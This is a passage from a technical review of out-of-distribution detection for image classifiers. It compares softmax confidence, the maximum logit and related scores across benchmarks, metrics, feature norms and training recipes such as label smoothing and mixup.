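Noise is the easiest kind of OOD image in the table to detect by AUROC but the hardest by FPR95, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts nearly all the noise.

Both figures can be correct. If every noise image receives the same score and 84% of ID images score higher, AUROC is 84%. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID images is then below the noise score, so it also accepts every noise image, and FPR95 is 100%. Random noise images look much alike, so their real scores probably fall in a narrow band. ODIN moved this band below most of the ID scores, which cut FPR95 to 1.0% for Gaussian noise and 0.1% for uniform noise.

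The example also shows that far out-of-distribution data isn't always easy to detect. Noise resembles no CIFAR-100 class, yet MSP would have misclassified almost all of it as in-distribution at this threshold.

A new score can also improve one measure and worsen another. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with resized scenes from iSUN as the OOD data, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 40.6% to 21.3% and raised AUROC from 92.5% to 93.7%. But the area under the precision-recall curve, with ID as the positive class, fell from 91.7% to 91.2%. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, so this area falls when a few OOD images get some of the highest scores. Those images hardly affect FPR95, because its threshold lies near the bottom of the ID scores.

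Small differences in AUROC are therefore weak evidence about performance at a fixed threshold. Calibrated temperature's AUROC gain of 0.06 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 could come with a better or a worse FPR95.

FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. For example, *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) tests on the OpenOOD datasets but counts ID as positive, whereas OpenOOD counts OOD as positive.

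RankOOD uses the order of the other logits as well as the largest one. When a classifier correctly labels an image as a cat, dog might usually have the second-highest logit and truck the lowest. An OOD image can get a high logit for cat without the other classes following that order. Denipitiyage and colleagues find the typical order for each predicted class, train a new network to reproduce it, and then penalise images that depart from it. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, their method came second on near-OOD data and third on far-OOD data in a comparison with 34 others.

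This suggests that the lower logits hold useful information about near-OOD images. But the result doesn't show how much of that information an ordinary classifier's logits contain, because RankOOD trains the network to order its logits consistently. RankOOD also learns the weights in its score from validation data that includes OOD images, whereas MSP and the maximum logit require no fitting.

### Unknown classes from the same dataset

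The near-OOD groups in OpenOOD still combine images from different datasets. A stricter test takes the known and unknown classes from a single dataset, so that a detector can't rely on differences in how people collected or processed the images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* does this by randomly choosing 80 CIFAR-100 classes for training and using the other 20 as OOD data.

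A random split makes the unknown classes very close to the known ones. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five classes, and one group is maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. If oak is among the 20 held-out classes, the chance that the other four trees are also held out is only about 0.1%. The network has therefore almost certainly learned at least one kind of tree, and it can give an oak a high logit because the two look similar.

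ODIN's advantage over MSP almost disappeared in this test. On a DenseNet trained on all of CIFAR-100, by contrast, ODIN raised AUROC from 83.0% to 97.1% for cropped TinyImageNet images and from 70.4% to 90.7% for resized ones. The paper found that detection generally got harder as the statistical distance between the ID and OOD images shrank, and the held-out classes were the extreme case.

Zhang and colleagues agree that splitting one dataset is a good way to study near-OOD detection, but object that it reduces the number of classes and makes the task less realistic. As a compromise, each of their own near-OOD groups includes one dataset from the same source as the ID images, which keeps differences in style small without removing any training classes.

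### Grouping by distance in CLIP

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, instead of human judgement to measure how near or far OOD datasets are. It converts every image into a CLIP feature vector and computes four distances between each OOD dataset and the ID data. Two compare whole datasets and ignore class labels. The third measures how far OOD images are from the average image of the nearest ID class, and the fourth compares OOD images with text descriptions of the classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the OOD datasets into three groups.

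For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near group is the same as in OpenOOD. The middle group contains iSUN, cropped and resized LSUN images, and SVHN, though OpenOOD treats SVHN as far-OOD. The far group contains Places365 and Textures. By one measure, SVHN is the farthest dataset from CIFAR-10 as a whole, at 0.70 compared with 0.64 for Places365. But its distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 class average is only 0.86, compared with 1.15 for Places365, and the clustering uses all four measures.

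The groups also depend on the ID dataset. With TinyImageNet as ID, iSUN and both versions of LSUN move to the near group, leaving SVHN as the only far-OOD dataset. This method doesn't use any of the detectors under test, so its groups aren't circular in the way OpenOOD's ImageNet groups are. But they depend on CLIP's measure of similarity and on the choice of exactly three groups.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 networks, an older convolutional design, on four ID datasets. They compared about 20 scores, including variations of many of them, and used three training methods that each teach a network to estimate its own confidence. One of their two measures is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), for which lower is better. It is the share of all test images that the detector accepts by mistake, averaged as the accepted portion grows from none of the images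 to all of them.

In their OOD tests, they keep only the ID images that the network classified correctly, which leaves OOD images as the only possible mistakes. If π is the share of test images that are OOD, the definition then gives

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

For one network and one OOD dataset, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC over those images. Its value also depends on the number of OOD images. An AUROC of 90% corresponds to an AUGRC of 0.15 if half the images are OOD, but 0.05 if a quarter are, so a higher AUGRC on one OOD dataset than on another doesn't show that the first is harder. Their other measure, AURC, uses the error rate among only the accepted images and can order detectors differently.

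Ranking the scores within each test and averaging the ranks avoids comparing raw values across datasets. Statistical tests then identify a top group of scores whose average ranks don't differ significantly. A score in this group is hard to distinguish from the best, but that doesn't prove it performs equally well.

On near-OOD data, the maximum logit is consistently in the top group for VGG-13, along with the energy score and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to training images. It becomes less competitive as OOD images get more distant and as the number of classes grows. The paper's explanations of the VGG-13 results focus on these scores for each ID dataset:

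| ID dataset | Classes | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Maximum logit, energy score, NNGuide |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | Maximum logit, energy score, NNGuide |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | fDBD |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | CTM, NNGuide |

fDBD measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the boundaries between classes. CTM uses the angle between the feature vector and the closest class's weight vector. It is close to a maximum logit that ignores the lengths of both vectors.

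SuperCIFAR-100 uses CIFAR-100 images with coarse labels, such as "tree" in place of "oak", so comparing the two datasets should show the effect of the number of classes on the same kind of image. The maximum logit is among the leading scores with coarse labels but not with fine ones. This result is compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about many similar classes, which might suggest the opposite, because they compared the maximum logit with MSP. The maximum logit can improve on MSP as classes are added and still do worse than scores that use the feature vector.

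Two results in the paper suggest that SuperCIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-100 in more than its labels. One distance that ignores labels is 0.003 between the training and test images of CIFAR-100, but 0.075 for SuperCIFAR-100. The two values would be identical if both datasets used the same images in the same split. The best AUGRC for detecting misclassified ID images was also worse with coarse labels, at about 145 compared with 53 for fine labels (both apparently multiplied by 1,000), although choosing among 20 broad classes should normally be easier than choosing among 100. Both differences would make sense if the coarse-label test included kinds of object that were missing from training, such as a willow when the network had seen only other trees. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the number of classes than it first appears.

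### Why the two comparisons seem to conflict

In OpenOOD, the maximum logit does better against MSP on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find it most competitive on near-OOD data. Differences in which detectors it is compared with explain much of this conflict. A score can improve relative to MSP as images get more distant while other detectors improve more. OpenOOD also finds that the maximum logit trails KNN and ViM on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, even though it beats MSP.

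The near-OOD results for CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile. In OpenOOD, MSP, KNN and ViM all beat the maximum logit, but in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests with VGG-13, the maximum logit is in the top group. The networks and training methods differ, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier remove misclassified ID images before testing. This ought to help MSP in particular, because misclassified images tend to have a low MSP and would otherwise look like OOD images. They also tune a temperature on validation data and apply it to every score that uses logits. This brings their MSP closer to a calibrated temperature but doesn't change how the maximum logit ranks images. Neither choice explains the maximum logit's better result, so the network and its training are the more likely causes.

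Three of the middle group's four datasets for CIFAR are iSUN and the two versions of LSUN, and Zhang and colleagues excluded resized LSUN because of its artefacts. A score may therefore do well on this group by detecting the effects of resizing. The far group, which includes Places365 and Textures, doesn't use those datasets, so it provides better evidence that feature-based scores overtake the maximum logit.

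If the goal is to find misclassified ID images, the ranking changes again, and MSP and other scores based on softmax probabilities lead for every ID dataset. In a worked example on CIFAR-10, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the energy score last of six scores. The maximum logit is usually close to the energy score, so someone who replaces MSP with the maximum logit to catch more OOD images may catch fewer misclassified ID images.

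Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the same ID datasets, and the maximum logit no longer stood out, even on near-OOD data. The most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient at the last layer, and a method that measures how well a model of the training features reconstructs a new feature vector. However, the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, and TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR, consists of ImageNet classes. The pretraining data therefore probably included many of the supposedly unknown objects. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they didn't check this overlap exhaustively.

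## Why the maximum logit can beat softmax confidence

The maximum logit outperforms MSP on average, and its gain is larger on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. An explanation should account for both. Researchers have mostly looked at how softmax treats similar classes and how strongly a network's features respond to unfamiliar images.

### Similar classes

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to visually similar classes, which split the probability of an ID image. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are fairly distinct, but ImageNet-1K includes many dog breeds. A dog whose breed is hard to determine gets a low MSP even though the image is ID.

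Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one dog image a logit of 10 for a single breed and 0 for every other class. The image's MSP is 95.7%. A second dog image gets logits of 10 for five breeds and 0 for the rest, so its MSP is 19.8%. An OOD image with one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0 has an MSP of 74.9%, which places it above the second dog image. The maximum logit is 10 for both dog images and 8 for the OOD image, so it ranks both dog images higher.

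Hendrycks and colleagues argue that logits suit problems with many classes because the number of classes doesn't affect them. That is true of any single logit, but the largest of 1,000 logits has more chances to be high than the largest of ten. An OOD image needs to resemble only one class to get a high score. More classes could therefore hurt the maximum logit too, so the argument explains its advantage over MSP only if they hurt MSP more.

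The method that compares softmax probabilities with a template for each class was partly a test of this reasoning. An image of a dog whose probability is split among five breeds can match its template well if the network usually splits such images that way. If these splits cause many of MSP's errors, the templates should recover much of the maximum logit's gain over MSP. On the three ImageNet-1K tests with photographs (Textures, LSUN and Places365), the mean AUROC was 78.0% for MSP, 81.0% for the templates and 82.3% for the maximum logit. The templates also recovered about half of the far-OOD gain on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. These results are reasonable evidence that split probabilities cause some of MSP's errors, although the templates may also help for other reasons.

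### Testing the effect of more classes

If look-alike classes are the cause, the gain should grow as classes become more numerous and more finely divided. The OpenOOD v1.5 results couldn't isolate this effect. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the two scores on known and novel classes from the same or closely related datasets. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset | Known classes | Novel classes | MSP | Maximum logit |
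|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| ImageNette | 6 | 4 | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, easy novel classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 78.54% | 81.81% |
| ImageNet-1K, hard novel classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 71.83% | 73.17% |

ImageNette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as golf ball and church. With six of them as known classes, the maximum logit outperformed MSP by 3.0 points, close to its 3.3-point lead with 1,000 known classes and easy novel ones. Both tests used a ResNet-34. The ImageNette result is an average over five random splits, with a standard deviation of about 3 points for each score, so the gain is uncertain. Still, the result does not suggest that the maximum logit needs hundreds of similar classes to do better than MSP.

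Shijo and colleagues tested six pretrained networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes on the same six OOD datasets. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit lowered AUROC by 2.8 points for an EfficientNetV2 and raised it by 5.5 points for a MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. MSP had the higher AUROC on five of the six networks. The gain must therefore depend on the network's design and training, not only on the number of classes.

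In the same tests, the maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than MSP on five of the six networks, and the average fell from 58.3% to 54.5%. Shijo and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so the ID images with the lowest scores set the threshold. Under MSP, these should include many images whose softmax probability is split between similar classes. The maximum logit may raise the scores of those images while ranking the rest slightly worse, which would improve FPR95 without improving AUROC.

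A cleaner test would train the same kind of network on the same photographs with coarse and fine labels, then compare the maximum logit with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) did part of this in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, training ResNet-50 networks on photographs of 745 bird species labelled by species, genus, family or order. The maximum logit detected birds from new genera, families and orders better when the network had been trained on species labels than on broader ones. The main comparison leaves out MSP, so it can't show whether finer labels widened the gap between the two scores.

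The gain also depends on the OOD images, which similarity among the known classes can't explain by itself. Dietterich and Guyer used the same 1,000 known classes in both ImageNet-1K tests, so softmax should split the probabilities of ID images to the same extent in both. But the gain fell from 3.3 points on easy novel classes to 1.3 on hard ones. That difference has to come from how the network responds to the novel images.

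### Feature strength

The formula for a logit can be rewritten to separate the strength of the features from their direction:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k + b_k

The norm ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length of the feature vector and measures how strongly the network responds to the image overall. The angle θ_k lies between the feature vector and the weight vector of class k, and its cosine measures how well the response matches that class. The weight norms ‖w_k‖ are usually similar across classes by the end of training, so differences in the maximum logit come mainly from the feature norm and the largest cosine.

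If the constants b_k are zero, doubling the feature vector doubles every logit. This has the same effect on softmax as halving the temperature, so MSP depends on feature strength too. But another class with a logit close to the maximum can easily keep MSP low even when the features are strong. In the following invented example, the three classes are cat, dog and truck, and every weight norm is 1.

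| Image | Feature norm | Cosines | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat that resembles a dog (ID) | 20 | 0.5, 0.4, −0.9 | 10, 8, −18 | 88.1% | 10 |
| Airplane (OOD) | 10 | 0.5, −0.2, −0.3 | 5, −2, −3 | 99.9% | 5 |

Both images have a largest cosine of 0.5. The maximum logit ranks the cat higher only because its features are twice as strong, while MSP ranks the airplane higher because it has no close second class.

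Training may lead a classifier to produce weaker features for unfamiliar images. A longer feature vector widens the gaps between logits, which lowers the loss on a correctly classified image. The network therefore learns to produce long feature vectors for its training images, but it is not trained to do so for other images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes this effect and also warns that unrecognisable patterns or adversarial attacks can activate a network's features strongly. Its detector uses the feature norm from the network block that best separates ID images from artificial OOD images made from them.

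Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the features of OOD images concentrate around one point. They score each image by how far its features are from that point, and treat images farther away as more familiar. Dietterich and Guyer found a similar pattern in a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Training had moved the features of the known classes outwards into six clusters, while the features of most images from the other four classes stayed near the centre.

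### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, rather than by detecting new ones. For example, a network trained to classify cats, dogs and trucks may have features for fur, ears and wheels but none for tentacles. An image of a jellyfish would activate few of the features that raise any class's logit, so its maximum logit would be low.

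In the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, images from known classes had an average of about 10 strongly active features (activation above 1), compared with about 6 for images from novel classes.

To check that the missing features describe the object itself, they trained another network on eight PASCAL VOC classes and tested it on seven others. They heavily blurred the object in each known image and left the background unchanged. Any feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. They then compared each novel image with the average known image of its predicted class and calculated how much each kind of feature contributed to the difference in logits.

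For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfall was about 7.5. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this, features that normally respond when the object is absent and lower the logit accounted for 1.1, and all other features accounted for about 0.2. Across the 857 novel images, the object features that raise the logit caused nearly all the variation in the score.

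This is direct evidence of what the maximum logit measures in that network. It also helps explain the errors, because those features were more active than usual in the novel images with the highest scores. But the network was a weak detector, with an AUROC of 67.1%, and the experiment didn't compare the maximum logit with MSP.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **Distance from class averages.** They predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average after adjusting for how the features vary. This distance includes features that don't matter for that class. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 59.7%, compared with 88.3% for the maximum logit.
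- **Hidden objects.** If an object is mostly hidden, its familiar features should disappear and the network should mistake it for a novel one. Blurring the known PASCAL objects reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Extra training classes.** Learning more classes should produce more informative features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the ten known ones during training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten known logits.

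The Mahalanobis distance may have failed because of how it handles the feature norm, so its results are weaker evidence than they seem. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that in several networks the distance depends strongly on this norm, so an OOD image with a small feature norm can look in-distribution. Scaling every feature vector to the same length reduced the problem and greatly improved detection. KNN, another distance-based score, beat the maximum logit on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5.

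The result with extra classes has another possible explanation. If oak is a novel class, the 80 additional classes probably include other trees. Training on those trees teaches the network to give tree-like images low logits for the ten known classes, which could help it reject oaks even without better features.

The hypothesis predicts two further failures, which Dietterich and Guyer didn't test. An adversarial attack should be able to hide a novel object by raising the logit of any known class. A novel object should also go undetected if the image contains a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the maximum logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately.

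*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports experiments that agree with the hypothesis. With handwritten digits as the ID data, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise, which shares fewer features with digits. However, almost any explanation based on similarity would predict this result.

*COSTARR* (2025) treats the hypothesis as a limitation of logit-based scores. These scores tend to reject an image when familiar features are missing, but fail when familiar features appear with unexpected ones. This failure follows from the blind spot that *CORE* describes, since an unexpected feature may hardly affect the logits.

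### Separating the norm from the cosine

If weak features produced most of the maximum logit's advantage, the feature norm should be a good OOD score by itself. Zhang and Xiang (2023) tested this in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by scoring images separately with the largest cosine and the feature norm. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 and averaged AUROC over six OOD datasets.

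They trained one network with the standard loss, one with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult training images, and one with center loss, which pulls the features of each class towards their average.

| Score | Standard loss | Focal loss | Center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.21% | 82.06% | 74.92% |
| Largest cosine | 81.78% | 81.52% | 78.96% |
| Feature norm | 56.93% | 43.85% | 64.88% |
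| Maximum logit | 80.96% | 80.18% | 78.98% |
| Decoupled score (DML) | 82.34% | 83.14% | 80.34% |

With the standard loss, the largest cosine beat MSP by 5.6 points and the maximum logit by 0.8, while the feature norm was only slightly better than chance. With focal loss, the norm was worse than chance because OOD images tended to have larger feature norms than ID images. Zhang and Xiang conclude that the cosine accounts for most of the maximum logit's ability to detect OOD images and that the norm reduces it.

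They also argue that the difference between MSP and the maximum logit comes mainly from the feature norm, because softmax removes much of that information. Their results don't support this for the standard network, where the largest cosine, which ignores the norm, beats MSP by more than the maximum logit does. The largest cosine and the maximum logit both ignore how well an image matches the other classes, which protects them from look-alike classes. The result therefore fits the similar-classes explanation better than one based on the feature norm.

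Zhang and Xiang also found that the average feature norm was lower for OOD images than for ID test images throughout training. The norm's AUROC can still be only 57%, because two groups can have different averages and overlap heavily. They suggest that an ordinary network can reduce its training loss by increasing the norms of easy images while neglecting difficult ones. The norm would then partly measure how easy an image is to classify. When they trained the network to classify by cosine instead, the norm's AUROC rose from 56.9% to 76.4%.

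Their combined score, DML, adds the two parts after putting them on a common scale:

S_DML(x) = λ · max_k cos θ_k + ‖h‖

The weight λ was chosen using Gaussian noise. On the standard network, DML beat the largest cosine by 0.6 points, so the norm adds some information. DML beat the maximum logit on five of the six OOD datasets, but on cropped LSUN images, where feature strength seems to help more, it scored 87.6% compared with the maximum logit's 92.9%. Its average FPR95 was also slightly worse, at 74.0% compared with 73.1% for the maximum logit.

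The feature norm was much more useful on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. Using it alone gave the worst result of any λ setting tested, but its AUROC in the paper's plot is still above 80%. For the same ResNet-50, MSP had an AUROC of 81.8%, the maximum logit 86.6% and DML 87.3%. The norm could therefore contribute to the maximum logit's gain on this network, even though it explains little on CIFAR-100.

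Other researchers have also found OOD images with strong features. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that these features can raise the maximum logit, and replaces that score with the cosine between an image's features and the average features of each class. *Mahalanobis++* reports that NINCO images, which OpenOOD v1.5 places in its near-OOD group, tend to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images. Unfamiliar images therefore tend to produce weak features in some networks and datasets, but this tendency may reverse for near-OOD data.

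The familiarity hypothesis is compatible with these results because it doesn't require the whole feature vector to be weak. A novel image may lack the features of its predicted class while strongly activating others. The feature norm then stays large, but the cosine with that class's weight vector falls, and so does the logit.

The cosine can detect some unexpected features that the maximum logit misses. Suppose an image has a feature norm of 10 and a largest cosine of 0.6, which gives a maximum logit of 6 if the weight norms are 1. If a previously inactive feature with zero weight for every class then activates with a strength of 10, the feature norm rises to 14.1 and the largest cosine falls to 0.42, but the maximum logit is still 6. This could be one reason the cosine does better in Zhang and Xiang's tests, although they didn't test this mechanism.

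### Information in the other logits

The maximum logit avoids the effect of look-alike classes by ignoring every logit except the largest. Liang, Hou and colleagues object that this discards potentially useful information about the other classes. Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's 1,000 logits from largest to smallest and tested each rank by itself as a score. In all eight networks they examined, at least one lower-ranked logit separated ID from OOD images as well as the largest logit did.

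The useful logit ranks varied between networks. In EVA, a vision transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated ImageNet-1K from iNaturalist well, while the two datasets' values overlapped heavily for the 2nd and 350th. In ResNet-50d, the 350th was useful too, but the values for the 2nd still overlapped.

For a given largest logit, raising the other logits lowers MSP, leaves the maximum logit unchanged and raises the energy score. Shijo and colleagues found that each of these scores had the best average FPR95 on at least one network.

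| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Their method, Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration (ATLI), chooses which logits to use and whether to add or subtract them:

S_ATLI(x) = z′_(1) + (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} s_i z′_(i)

Here z′_(i) is the i-th largest logit after subtracting its average over training images and dividing by its standard deviation. M is the set of selected ranks, and |M| is their number. The sign s_i is +1 if that logit is usually higher for ID images and −1 if it is usually lower.

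ATLI makes these choices using artificial OOD examples instead of real OOD images. It creates the examples by blending pairs of training images from different classes and by generating unusual feature vectors. It then keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate these examples from the training images. Estimating the settings from 1,000 training images worked almost as well as using 100,000.

Compared with the maximum logit, ATLI lowered the average FPR95 across six networks from 54.51% to 47.78% and raised the average AUROC from 81.89% to 86.86%. Using the 10th to 80th largest logits for every network was nearly as good, with an FPR95 of 50.20% and an AUROC of 86.75%. However, Shijo and colleagues chose that range after looking at results on real OOD data.

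These results show that the largest logit alone is not the best logit-based score, and that adding every other logit in the same way can fail because some ranks carry little information and others need the opposite sign. A negative sign makes sense if every image's logits have roughly the same mean, as softmax training tends to ensure. High logits for a few classes then require lower logits for the rest, so low values can indicate a familiar image. This doesn't explain why a positive sign works better for MobileNetV3. Training choices such as label smoothing may contribute, but Shijo and colleagues don't test the cause.

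### High logits and uncertain labels in near-OOD images

A near-OOD image often shares many features with the known classes. For example, if a network has learned maples and willows but not oaks, an oak can activate the network's features for bark, branches and leaves, giving both known trees high logits. MSP may then reject the oak because its label is uncertain, while the maximum logit accepts it.

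An ID dog that could belong to several breeds produces the same pattern. MSP tends to reject both the dog and the oak, while the maximum logit tends to accept both. Which score works better on a near-OOD test may therefore depend on how often each kind of image occurs. Far-OOD images are less likely to have such high logits, so the maximum logit can accept the ambiguous dog without accepting as many OOD images.

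The network confidently mistakes some near-OOD images for a similar known class, which Lang and colleagues call a "familiarity trap". Both MSP and the maximum logit give these images a high score. For birds, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 68.0% when the novel species belonged to a known genus. Detection generally improved as novel classes became more distant in the biological classification, but it got worse for plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the network has learned some of their features.

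They also tried to reduce the trap by training networks to avoid features shared across a genus, family or order. This raised AUROC for new species in known genera from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. But training that encouraged shared features also raised AUROC, to 69.3% for birds and 76.6% for insects. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that shared features cause the trap.

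Researchers have tested several parts of this account separately. Dietterich and Guyer linked lower maximum logits to missing object features, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers are less certain about ImageNet photographs with more than one valid label. Near-OOD images with high logits and uncertain labels may explain the cases where the maximum logit does worse than MSP, but this is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could compare how many of these near-OOD images and how many ambiguous ID images the maximum logit accepts but MSP rejects.

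## How the training recipe and architecture change the result

Training determines the features and logits, so the same score can work well on one network and badly on another with the same design. A classifier's accuracy on known classes does not reliably predict how well it detects unknown ones, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose a network. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case that accuracy does predict detection, using the maximum logit as their main score. In later experiments, however, some training recipes raised accuracy but made the maximum logit much worse at detecting unknown classes.

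### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Open-set recognition means classifying images from known classes and detecting images from new ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on some classes of a dataset and treated the rest as unknown. With CIFAR-10, for example, they used six known classes and four unknown ones. They repeated this for several datasets and compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC for MSP and two versions of ARPL, a method that changes how the network learns its classes. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

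That figure pools easy datasets with hard ones. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and digit classes left out of training are fairly easy to detect, while both tasks are harder on TinyImageNet. Accuracy and detection would therefore show some correlation even if better training did nothing for detection. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, and changing only the training.

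| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple recipe | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, gradually falling learning rate | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with stronger image augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs with a learning-rate warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| The same with label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

The correlation here was 0.93. Training a single network better raised AUROC by 13.4 points, while switching from MSP to the maximum logit under the simple recipe raised it by only 0.7. The choice of score mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the switch raised the AUROC of a well-trained network from 90.1% to 93.6%.

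Vaze and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using the easy and hard sets of novel classes that Dietterich and Guyer later used. Across several architectures, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 on the easy classes and 0.88 on the hard ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both. Networks in one family differ mainly in size, so this result supports choosing a larger ResNet over a smaller one, but it gives little guidance for choosing between ResNets of the same size trained with different recipes.

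They offer two explanations. The first is that a classifier with a lower test error should be better calibrated, and so less confident about unfamiliar images. But calibration describes confidence on in-distribution images, and Guo and colleagues found that modern networks can be accurate and badly calibrated. The second is that better training lengthens the feature vectors of known images more than those of unknown ones, which helps the maximum logit separate the two. This depends on a loss that keeps rewarding larger logits, and some newer recipes remove that reward.

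### A more accurate ResNet-50 that detects less

Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50. The second set, trained with a newer recipe, raises ImageNet-1K accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%. Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that it also lowers the maximum logit's AUROC from 83.0% to 72.8%, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data. This drop of 10.2 percentage points, which they report as a relative drop of 12%, is more than twice the maximum logit's largest gain over MSP in OpenOOD v1.5. FPR95 rose from 53.0% to 84.8%. They report similar trends for other convolutional networks and for transformers.

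The newer recipe changes many things at once, so Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet-200, adding one change at a time to the old recipe. Five of the changes had little effect on the maximum logit's AUROC. Two of these alter only the image. Random erasing blanks out part of it, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation, such as a change in brightness. The other three affect the optimisation: longer training, a different weight decay, and averaging the weights over the course of training.

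Label smoothing and mixup, the two changes that substantially lowered AUROC, both alter the labels. Mixup alone lowered AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0% while raising accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9%. With the full recipe, shortened to 100 epochs, AUROC fell to 82.8%.

The same changes moved the AUROC of KNN, the feature-distance score, by one point or less. Feature distances therefore still separated ID and OOD images about as well as before, and most of the damage appeared in the logits.

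### Label smoothing and mixup

An ordinary training label assigns 100% to the correct class. Label smoothing takes a share β of this, usually 10%, and spreads it evenly over all K classes. For the network with cat, dog and truck classes, a cat's label becomes 93.3% cat, 3.3% dog and 3.3% truck.

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and weights their labels by area.

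With an ordinary label, the network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, but with smoothed labels the loss is lowest at a finite gap. In the three-class example, this ideal gap is log(93.3/3.3), or about 3.3. For the 70/30 blend, the ideal gap between cat and dog is only about 0.85.

The effect also appears in a single training step. The model gave the earlier cat photograph a cat probability of 94.6%. With the unsmoothed label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the cat logit was −0.054, so gradient descent raises that logit. Label smoothing reduces the target to 0.933, which makes the derivative 0.946 − 0.933 = +0.013, so gradient descent lowers the logit instead.

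Xiong and colleagues state as a general proposition that one step of gradient descent with label smoothing or mixup raises the largest logit by less than ordinary training would, or lowers it by more. For label smoothing, the derivative of the loss with respect to the largest logit changes by β(1 − 1/K) if that logit belongs to the correct class. If the network has misclassified the image, the change is −β/K, which has the opposite sign but is very small when there are many classes. The proposition therefore describes correctly classified images, which make up most of the training data once a network is accurate.

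Smaller logits don't have to harm detection. Dividing every logit by 2 leaves the maximum logit's ranking unchanged, as with any fixed temperature. The second proposition concerns unequal shrinkage. Suppose training reduces the maximum logit of ID images by a proportion r_ID and that of OOD images by r_OOD. An ID image with an original maximum logit of s_ID still scores at least as high as an OOD image with s_OOD only if

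(1 − r_ID) s_ID ≥ (1 − r_OOD) s_OOD

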